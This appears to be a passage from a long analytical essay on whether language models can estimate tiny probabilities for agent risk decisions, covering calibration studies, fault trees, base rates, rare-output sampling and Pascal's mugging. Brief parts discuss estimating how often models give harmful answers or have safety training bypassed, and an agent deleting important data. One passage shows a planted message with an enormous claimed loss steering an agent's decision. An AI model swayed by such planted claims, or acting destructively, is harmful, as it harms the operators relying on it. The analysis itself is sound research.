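A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest efficiency for every model. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B, and from 0.71 to 0.79 for a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. GPT-5.2's gain stayed the same when Dai and Wang raised the randomness of its output or reworded the prompt. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the lowest separation for every model.

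For rare catastrophes, this redesign would make things worse. The lowest answer above zero on a 0–20 scale corresponds to 5%, which is 25 times the database command's break-even probability. Dai and Wang also set their thresholds at 90% and 95% of the scale, so the improvement concerns only high confidence.

Their other changes support the habit view better. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the answers bunched more tightly near the top. A model that converted an internal estimate to the new scale should have spread its answers over the whole range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered 3.1% of the range, or about one point, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

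The models also continued to give round numbers on a scale from 3 to 38. Only 7 of its 36 values are multiples of five, but these made up 58% to 68% of the ratings. Between 9% and 21% of responses fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even shortening the standard scale to 0–97 lowered every model's efficiency slightly, which suggests that the models have a strong habit of using a scale that ends at 100.

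A defender of stated probabilities can object that Dai and Wang required whole numbers, so their results partly reflect the answer format. This is true at the low end, where no whole number lies between 0 and 1. The format explains the clustering less well, because the models could have answered 93 or 97 but rarely did. In a pilot that didn't require whole numbers, only about 8% of the responses contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". But a whole number is precise enough for a confidence near 90%, and the models' preference for whole numbers might disappear when the question is about a one-in-a-million risk.

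### Where habitual answers could come from

On a whole-percent scale, an estimate of 0.1% has to be reported as 0 or 1, and prompts often define 0 as meaning that the event will definitely not happen. A model that avoids so strong a claim will write 1, producing a floor effect, while a model that picks the nearest number will write 0. The scale loses information in both cases, but which error a given model makes has to be tested, and confidence ratings on quiz questions don't test it.

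Round numbers in training text are a second possible cause. A language model learns to continue text the way its training text usually continues, and some numbers are much more common there than others. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that numbers ending in 5 occur more often in large training datasets than numbers ending in 7. "1%" and "one in a million" are stock phrases for small risks, while "0.03%" is not, so a model might produce a stock phrase whatever the risk.

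Dai and Wang tested part of this explanation by reading the token probabilities of two models at the point where each wrote its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94% in Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, the shares fell to 67% and 70%. The preference for multiples of five is therefore present before the model writes a number. Its origin is still uncertain, because people also round their confidence, and a model could have learned the same rounding from examples that developers wrote for later training. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often each number appears.

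Writing numbers as tokens could add another error. A model produces "0.001%" in pieces, perhaps "0", ".", "001" and "%". An extra zero after the decimal point makes the stated risk ten times smaller, but during training on text, the penalty for a wrong token depends on the probability the model gave to the right token, not on how far the resulting number is from the correct one. Suppose that, after "0.", a model adds each further zero with a 20% chance regardless of the risk. It would then write a value below 0.1% in 20% of its answers, below 0.01% in 4% and below 0.001% in 0.8%. Very small numbers would be rare because they need more zeros. This is conjecture, as the 20% is invented and a capable model may well determine the whole number before it starts writing.

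A fourth explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model using examples and ratings of its answers. If raters dislike "0%" as reckless and "0.0004%" as falsely precise, a model could learn to write "about 1%" for anything unlikely. This would create a floor and compress the scale, but the evidence on post-training at least partly suggests the opposite effect. Lovering and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, concentrated its output too heavily on one option. They also cite work in which training on human ratings made models favor phrases like "I am certain" over "Maybe". A tendency toward certainty would produce "0%" instead of "about 1%". No experiment on rare risks supports either tendency, and a model could have both, hedging on some prompts and being too certain on others.

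### What models mean by "unlikely"

A system can ask a model for a phrase instead of a number, as DeLLMa does, but something must still turn the phrase into a probability. In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models 11 expressions of probability. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models. Each model converted each expression ten times into a whole number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

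The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They rated "impossible" at almost exactly 0, "even chance" at 50 and "certain" at 100. Most of them gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. They also rated positive expressions such as "likely" too high, but by a smaller margin. The extra bias for negative words averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.05 in one test and 0.067 in another. It was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right for a sample of 19 models.

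The human benchmark is an average of widely differing readings. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* cites a study in which the middle half of people's readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. Reading a word even two points differently would change the sum for the database command by about 200 units.

Converting a verbal warning into a probability can greatly overstate the risk. Models assign the word "possible" a probability of about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. If one model writes that "data loss is possible" and a second converts the warning into a number, the catastrophe term could be around −5,100, even if the warning meant only that the risk was not zero.

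Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. It also introduced new errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50%, and in one trial it reversed the scale and rated it at 90%. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a value of 1 in a trial where it judged how likely the prompt's text was to occur naturally.

Petridis and colleagues also tested how accurately models convert numbers into words and back. They drew whole numbers from 0 to 100, asked each model for a matching phrase, and then asked the same model in a new query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original on average, while four small models had average errors above the 25 points that a program would get by always answering 50. Across all the trials, each model returned only 8 to 23 distinct numbers.

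Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each covers an interval 100/k points wide, and the average distance from the middle of an interval is a quarter of its width. The smallest possible average error is therefore

25 / k.

GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its error was at least about 1.7 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for an original number of 40%, but it is larger than any probability below 1%.

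The whole-number format also limits these results, because a model that would have put "impossible" at 0.3% had to write 0 or 1. The list of expressions has nothing between "very unlikely" and "impossible", such as "one in a million". The study shows that common probability words are too coarse for catastrophe calculations, but not whether models could use a finer vocabulary accurately.

### The same question in another form

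If a stated number reflected a stable estimate, different ways of asking for it should at least produce similar rankings of the same cases. In October 2026, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested this with five small Qwen2.5 models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and either answered or passed when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two.

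Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions to answer or pass, and 0.25 between labels and decisions. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but when a model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it still passed 27% of the time.

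These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Of the 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation for another format to match. The models also had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Even so, the result undermines a common defense of stated probabilities, that they are calibrated. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every measure, confidence derived from the labels had about half the calibration error of a measure based on agreement between repeated answers. But it was only half as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it stayed close to the average success rate.

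Newer models respond to evidence more reliably. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and a statement about it, and asked how likely the statement was. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 configurations, which included gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stated probability moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. This is strong evidence against the most extreme version of the habit view, at least for everyday events.

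The size of the movement still depended on the question's wording. When Jhang replaced "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that", the movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but more answers also moved in the wrong direction. In one case about two college football players, a Gemma 4 model lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that all the players were ten years old, but raised it to 100% when the prompt attributed the claim to "someone".

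A change in answer format had a larger effect at the extremes. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them, the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% dropped from 25% to 14% for gpt-6.1-sol, and from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2, a small open model. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because an average is extreme only if most of its parts are. Even so, a system that relied on the averages would use more moderate risk estimates for the same scenes.

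Repeating an identical prompt also changed the answer, by 2.3 points on average for gpt-6.1-sol and 9.6 for Qwen3-8B. The smaller figure is more than ten times the break-even probability of the database command. But most of these answers were far from zero, and the variation could be much smaller for events where a model's answers are near zero.

### Token probabilities and simple stated chances

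A token probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so it avoids the coarse answer scale. Lovering and colleagues tested whether token probabilities match the chances stated in a prompt. In one example, someone draws blindly from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model completes the sentence that names the color. The chance of red is about 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. GPT-4o-mini often chose the first color in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of the numbers.

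Post-training can make a roughly even chance look like a rare event, so an engineer who read these token probabilities as risks would make a very large error. "Blue" received at most 0.3%, although its true chance was 49.8%. If drawing blue meant losing 10,000 units, the catastrophe term would be about −30 instead of −4,975.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would *state* the wrong chance. A model can calculate 99/197 when a prompt asks for the probability and still complete a sentence with the more likely color every time. Lovering and colleagues assume that next-word probabilities should match the chances in the text, but a model trained to give the best answer has no particular reason to match them. Their marble problems also contained no rare events. The two numbers always came from the same range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 999), so neither color's chance could fall below about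 9%.

A designer who has both a model's stated probability for a risk and its token probabilities can't assume that one confirms the other. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B to rate their confidence in individual words or tokens of translations. The ratings had little to no correlation with the token probabilities, though the two were about equally weak at detecting translation errors. Even agreement between them would have been hard to interpret, since a translator can hesitate between two correct words.

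### Rare events without the whole-number limit

Jhang's study comes closest to removing the limits of the answer scale, because the prompt for a single estimate allowed decimals. However, the statements were about everyday scenes, and the analysis grouped all answers of 5% or less together, so it can't show whether the models distinguished 1% from 0.01%.

There appears to be no published study in which models estimated the probabilities of rare events with known frequencies using decimals or "1 in X" answers. Researchers have compared these answer formats in people, but those results can't replace a test on models.

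*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers indirect evidence for this view. It compared estimates from human experts with estimates from experts simulated by a language model, using a risk model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. As the assumed capabilities of the attackers' AI rose beyond anything yet observed, the human estimates implied a growing chance of extreme losses, while the simulated estimates showed no clear pattern and stayed more concentrated around the median. This fits the idea that a language model gives a similar spread of answers whatever the situation. But the comparison covered only one type of attack. It also rescaled the distributions to compare their shapes, so it doesn't show whether the simulated estimates were too high or too low.

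A direct test would use hazards with good records, such as hardware component failures, with true risks from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000,000. Each model would answer in whole percentages, in decimals and as "1 in X". If habit explains most of the answers, they will differ by large factors across the three formats, and the "1 in X" answers will cluster at a few values, such as 1,000 and 1,000,000, largely regardless of the hazard. If the whole-number scale has caused most of the error so far, the decimal and "1 in X" answers will match each other and fall roughly tenfold whenever the recorded risk does. Some of the failure rates would have to be hard to find in print, since a model could otherwise answer correctly by recalling a published number.

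## The view that small probabilities can be derived

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown at a nuclear power station instead of guessing it. They find out how often each pump, valve and generator fails, work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown, and combine the probabilities. Someone who wants language models to work the same way can accept that models tend to write habitual numbers for small risks. A model may still judge fairly well whether a permission check is likely to fail, and ordinary code can do the multiplication.

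A derived probability changes when the risk does. If an engineer adds a safeguard that works nine times in ten, the result is multiplied by 0.1. A colleague who disagrees with the result can point to the factor she would change. Errors in the factors also partly cancel. Suppose a model estimates five factors, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, whereas an answer in whole percentages can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

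*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities taken from expert judgment are unavoidable when doing nothing is just one of the options. It compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. This argument supports making an estimate but gives no reason to expect it to be accurate.

### Base rates

The simplest derivation counts past cases. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, includes a formula for turning a historical count into a probability. If an event happened k times in n years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

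1 − e^(−kt/n).

A hosting company that lost customer records twice in ten years would have about a 1.7% chance of losing some in the next month.

For a catastrophe, k is usually zero, and the formula then gives exactly zero however short the record is. An upper bound avoids this. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

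p ≈ 3/n,

and any higher risk would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 harmless clean-up commands, the bound is 0.3%, still above the database command's break-even point of 0.2%. The agent would need about 1,500 harmless commands to bring the bound down to 0.2%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

An expected-utility calculation should use the mean of the plausible risks rather than the bound, which is a cautious limit. The mean depends on the beliefs held before the first trial. If every risk from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely then, the mean after n harmless trials is 1/(n + 2). For 1,000 commands this is about 0.1%, so the agent would run the command, although it would refuse if it used the bound. That starting belief is hard to defend here because it implies a 50% chance of disaster on the first command. After 10,000 harmless commands, both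 the bound and this mean are well below 0.2%, so the agent can run the command whichever it uses.

Counting past cases fails when they differ from the new one. The agent's log may contain 1,000 harmless commands but only 12 on databases without a backup, and 12 trials give an upper bound of about 22% on the probability of harm. The log also leaves out commands that someone thought too dangerous to run, so it is poor evidence about a command that looks unusual. Records from companies that lost everything may also be missing, because those companies may no longer exist.

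*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents a program that adjusts a base rate for the details of the case. It converts the base probability p₀ into odds, p₀/(1 − p₀), and multiplies them by a ratio for each relevant fact. The ratio is the probability of the fact if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. Suppose 1 in 1,000 clean-up commands destroys records. A particular command contains a wildcard, which multiplies the odds by 5, and it worked when tested on a copy of the database, which multiplies them by 0.1. The probability that this command destroys records is then about 1 in 2,000.

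The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent given the outcome. If a reviewer approved the command because the rehearsal worked, multiplying by another 0.1 for the approval counts the same evidence twice and makes the risk look ten times too small. But the program records every factor, so a reader can at least find the duplicate.

### Breaking the event into conditions

When there are no past cases to count, a model can estimate the probability of a disaster by listing what would have to go wrong. Suppose the records are lost only if the command selects the wrong table, the rehearsal doesn't reveal this, the permission system doesn't block the command, monitoring doesn't stop the deletion in time, and nobody can recover the deleted files. If each condition has a 10% chance given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The model reaches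 this number without stating a probability below 10%. Engineers draw such calculations as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and branches into its possible causes. They multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all occur and add those of alternative causes, which is approximately correct when the causes are rare.

The result is very sensitive to errors in the same direction. If every condition really has a 20% chance, the risk is 32 times higher, or about 1 in 3,000. With a break-even point of 1 in 10,000, the agent should refuse instead of acting. Errors that all come from one model may well share a direction, for example if its training text made software safeguards look more reliable than they are. A model could also make the risk look 32 times smaller by adding five more conditions at 50% each, even if those conditions are always met whenever the first five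 are.

A common cause makes the calculation even less accurate. Suppose a configuration file gives the live database the test copy's name. This single mistake could defeat the rehearsal, the permission system and the monitoring, and send the recovery team to the wrong server. If such a mistake has a 1% chance and always leads to the loss of the records, the total risk is just over 1%. That is about a thousand times the product of the five conditions' probabilities, so their exact values barely affect the total.

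Engineers deal with this by giving shared causes their own branches. One standard method assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes it has in common with the others. Take two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.11%,

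about 11 times higher. For industrial machinery, maintenance records can supply the shared fraction, but a model that reviews one company's software will usually have to guess it.

A fault tree also gives a probability of zero to any cause that its author forgot. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such omissions, using a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to the branch for "all other problems". Car mechanics made the same mistake. Language models may or may not make it too, but a model that writes its own tree has to identify what it left out. A program could require a branch for all other causes. But if the named causes add up to 1 in 100,000, the extra branch will often be the largest, and its probability is again a direct guess about a rare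 event.

### Ranking against known risks

A model can also compare the event with others whose frequencies are on record. Suppose a company's logs show that 1 in 100 commands locks a table, 1 in 1,000 has to be reversed and 1 in 10,000 loses a single row. A program prompts the model to compare the chance that the new command destroys the records with the chance that a typical command causes each of these problems. If the model ranks the risk between a reversal and a lost row, the program can use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 3,200. If the ranking is right, this estimate is wrong by a factor of at most 3.2.

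This method requires models to compare likelihoods, an ability they have shown to some extent. In Dai and Wang's experiment, confidence ratings bunched at a few values but still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. The program can also check the comparisons for contradictions. If a model rates the event as more likely than a 1 in 1,000 problem but less likely than a 1 in 10,000 problem, the program can reject the estimate.

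Catastrophes, however, tend to be rarer than anything in the logs. If the event ranks below the 1 in 10,000 problem, the comparison gives only an upper limit, and the risk could be 1 in 20,000 or one in a billion. Other sources provide rarer reference events. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. But ranking a database command's risk against an asteroid's is hardly easier than stating a number. The units also differ, because the asteroid estimate is per year and the command's risk is per command. For an agent that runs 10,000 commands a year, one in a billion per command is 1 in 100,000 per year.

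### Correcting the stated number

A program can leave the model's method alone and correct its number afterwards. If a model compresses its probabilities, multiplying their log-odds by a constant greater than 1 spreads them out again. For a constant a, this is the same as raising the odds to the power a:

corrected odds = (p / (1 − p))^a.

A stated 1% has odds of 1 to 99. With a constant of 1.5, the corrected odds are 1 to 99^1.5, or about 1 to 985, which is a probability of about 0.1%. A stated 10% becomes 3.6%, and 50% stays the same. The 1.5 is only an example, and a real constant has to come from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known.

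In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) describe two standard corrections, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which apply the same parameters to every forecast. These corrections can't distinguish between risks to which the model gave the same number, so every command rated "1%" is changed to 0.1%, however much the true risks differ. They also can't correct a stated zero, because its log-odds are minus infinity and multiplying them by 1.5 changes nothing. A program could first replace every zero with a small number, but that choice would determine the result. Replacing zero with 0.5% gives a corrected risk of about 1 in 2,800, while replacing it with 0.1% gives about 1 in 32,000.

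Small errors in the constant also matter more at low probabilities. For a stated 0.1%, a constant of 1.3 gives about 1 in 7,900, and 1.7 gives about 1 in 126,000. A break-even point of 1 in 10,000 lies between them. The direction of the correction is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models' forecasts were overconfident, meaning too close to 0% or 100%. In that case the right constant would be below 1, and a constant of 0.8 raises a stated 1% to 2.5%.

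Dai and colleagues built a more flexible correction, a small language model that uses the question as well as the original forecast, so it can adjust two forecasts of "1%" differently. They report that it was generally better calibrated and more accurate than the standard corrections on questions from forecasting websites. Its training data limits its use for catastrophes. It was trained partly on human forecasts sorted into 100 equal bins, so 0.5% and 0.001% counted as the same forecast. It was also trained on the outcomes of 7,824 questions, but even if every question had been about a 1 in 100,000 risk, the expected number of events would have been less than one.

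### How models perform with these methods

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried several of these methods as prompts. They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions about events in late 2024, using 38 prompts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

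| Instruction added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (multiply rough guesses) | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the last of these changes was statistically significant, and it made the forecasts less accurate. The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did.

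These results are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The average forecast was between 43% and 48% for every prompt, and the tests included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Prompting a model to start with a base rate also helps little if the model makes up the rate, so an agent that can look up real counts might do better.

Another approach is to ask a model for several estimates in one answer and average them. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether this reduces bias in judgments about everyday scenes. In the tests, run that October and November, averaging made models' answers less extreme. In one example, gpt-6.1-sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number. When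 asked for five with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, which had a weighted average of 1.925%. The two highest estimates had a quarter of the weight but accounted for about half of the average. Averaging can therefore create its own floor, because a single estimate of 5% with a weight of 0.1 keeps the average at 0.5% or above.

Before collecting the main data, Jhang registered 45 tests. Some looked for biases in single answers, and others tested whether asking for five estimates changed those biases. Only 11 confirmed an effect in a clear direction, and only one of those effects was reliably larger than the minimum size set in advance. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had happened and then rated how likely it was. Asking for five estimates moved its answers about 10 points further from 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about 4 points on the same test. The extra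 estimates therefore had no consistent benefit. The correct answers to the study's base-rate problems ranged from 8.3% to 87.3%, so those problems provide no evidence about risks below 1%.

A later registered test on four models is more useful for the derivation view. Each prompt supplied the numbers needed to calculate a probability, and the average error depended strongly on how the model had to answer:

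| Way of answering | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 |
| Worked arithmetic | 0.76 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 |

Ignoring the weights when averaging the last set of answers changed the error by only 0.05 points, so most of the extra error came from asking for weights at all. The success of worked arithmetic supports the claim that models can calculate a probability from suitable inputs, but it wasn't universal. In an exploratory test with a different template for the steps, the error fell from 24.1 to 16.7 points for Nemotron 3.5 but rose from 15.7 to 25.4 for GPT-4o-mini. Doing the arithmetic in code is safer, and the models' main difficulty with rare events is more likely to be the inputs than the arithmetic.

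### The chance that the derivation is wrong

Suppose a derivation contains no visible mistakes and gives a risk of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total is then

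10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−6,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the derived figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. An argument that a catastrophe is impossible has the same weakness, because setting the first term to zero leaves the second unchanged.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. These figures cover different kinds of mistake, and Ord and colleagues recommend separately estimating the probabilities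 that the theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate and that the calculation is correct. In the database example, a missing branch would be a modelling error, while a misplaced decimal point would be a calculation error.

The error term sets a practical lower limit on what a derivation can show. If a language model's fault tree has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the tree is flawed, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000, whether the tree gives one in a million or one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. It reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40, which is far smaller than any plausible chance that the underlying argument is mistaken.

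One objection is that a flaw could equally mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree for risks in the middle of the range, but reply that when the derived risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that the error term can never disappear, because no argument is certain. It can shrink, though, if a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in a million, and the error term in the example falls to one in a billion. Two fault trees from the same language model would be much less independent, since both could omit the same cause.

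A more serious problem for a program that needs a number is that both parts of the error term are guesses. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion instead of one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that even crude ones can change how people read a very low estimate. Their argument is a convincing reason to distrust a derived risk of one in a billion, but the risk that replaces it depends on a direct judgment about a rare event, which the derivation was meant to avoid.

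### A model's own rare outputs

Researchers have had more success with the probability that a language model itself produces a particular rare output, because they can run the model as many times as their computing resources allow. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often small models would choose a given next token when the input was random text of a specified kind. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text. They then tested methods for estimating these probabilities with only 65,536 runs each.

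The most accurate approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 10,000 times more common than normal, a rare output from that input counts as 1/10,000 of a case. A second approach splits the model's internal activity in each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. Both were more accurate than simple sampling, which almost always returned zero.

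*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined the weaknesses of these methods. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and also returned zero. The second approach wrongly treats the two parts as independent, and it tended to overestimate. The paper's alternative keeps the cases closest to producing the rare output, generates similar ones, and repeats this over several rounds. If a tenth of the cases pass each of five rounds, the estimate is 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic is the same as for the five conditions in the database example, but the program measures each fraction on cases that have already passed the earlier rounds, so it doesn't need to assume that the rounds are independent.

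When overestimates and underestimates were weighted roughly equally, the new method was more accurate in two of the three models and about as accurate in the third. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An operator who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

Later work has moved towards realistic outputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied complete stories from a small model, including how often it writes one that is very hard to read. *SCARCE* (2026) also multiplies larger conditional probabilities to estimate failures such as a user getting past a model's safety training, and can report a one-sided bound on the risk. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026)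 sample from the original model and devote more of the sampling to partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare output. They report better efficiency and reliability on safety tasks, including with large modern models.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from common queries to rarer, more dangerous ones. For each test query, the researchers measured the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer. They then fitted a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, using the ten queries with the highest p. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, however, the average error was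 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, an assumption that may fail when users look for new ways to misuse a model.

None of this applies to most events in the world. Importance sampling requires knowing exactly how much it has changed the odds, and nobody can rerun next year with floods made 10,000 times more common. An operator could have a language model write a million accounts of next year and count the floods, but this would only measure how often the model writes about floods. *AlphaBet* warns its agents that running a guess through a simulation still produces a guess.

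Some catastrophes do begin with a model's output, and sampling can then be used to estimate one factor in the calculation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the example of an agent whose tool calls delete important data. Suppose sampling shows that the agent makes such calls in 1 of 100,000 runs. The chance that the deleted data was the only copy depends on the company's systems, and the operator may have to guess it. If that chance is 10%, the risk of permanent data loss is one in a million per run. Even if it is 100%, the risk from this cause is at most 1 in 100,000 per run, provided that the agent's real tasks resemble the test tasks.

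## The view that the decision should not rest on the number

With a gain of 1 unit and a possible loss of 10,000, the clean-up command looks worth running at a stated risk of 0% and far too dangerous at 1%. When a model's answers vary between those two values, the decision depends on the probability, which is the least certain quantity, while the gain is known well and the loss fairly well. A fault tree doesn't fully solve this, since the chance of a flaw in the tree is also a guess. Some philosophers and designers therefore look for a decision rule that keeps a tiny, doubtful probability from determining the action, however it was estimated.

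### Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument for such a rule is a short dialogue, Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to come back the next day with more than it contains. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, and Pascal answers that this is much harder to believe than a promise of 100 livres.

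The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected utility of paying is

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

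The argument uses only finite values. It assumes that a thousand times as many happy days are a thousand times as good, without limit, and that Pascal neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. Under these assumptions, a large enough promise makes the offer worth accepting at any non-zero probability, and the mugger names his promise after hearing the probability. If Pascal had said one in 10^30, the mugger could have offered 10^32 days.

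Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests that bigger promises deserve less belief. To block every offer, though, the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is unclear why the evidence should always justify that. Another reply is that refusing might bring an equally vast reward by some equally unlikely route, so the two cancel. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, find this promising for infinite payoffs in everyday choices, such as whether to have cake or ice cream. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the probabilities cancelled exactly every time. The mugger also doesn't need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny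 chance that an everyday act affects it.

The same trick works with threats. If someone plants a message claiming that the clean-up command will cause a loss of 10^18 units, an agent that assigns the claim a probability of 10^−16 calculates a catastrophe term of −100 and stops. *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on the design of AI agents, treats susceptibility to such gambles as a general vulnerability of expected-utility maximizers.

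### An unreliable number or a small one

The agent in Pascal's mugging could be wrong about the probability or about how to act on it. Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, distinguishes an epistemological flaw in the agent from the problem of how to treat unlikely events with high payoffs. Hájek and Jackson similarly list extremely low probabilities separately from imprecise and undefined ones when they discuss Pascal's Wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God.

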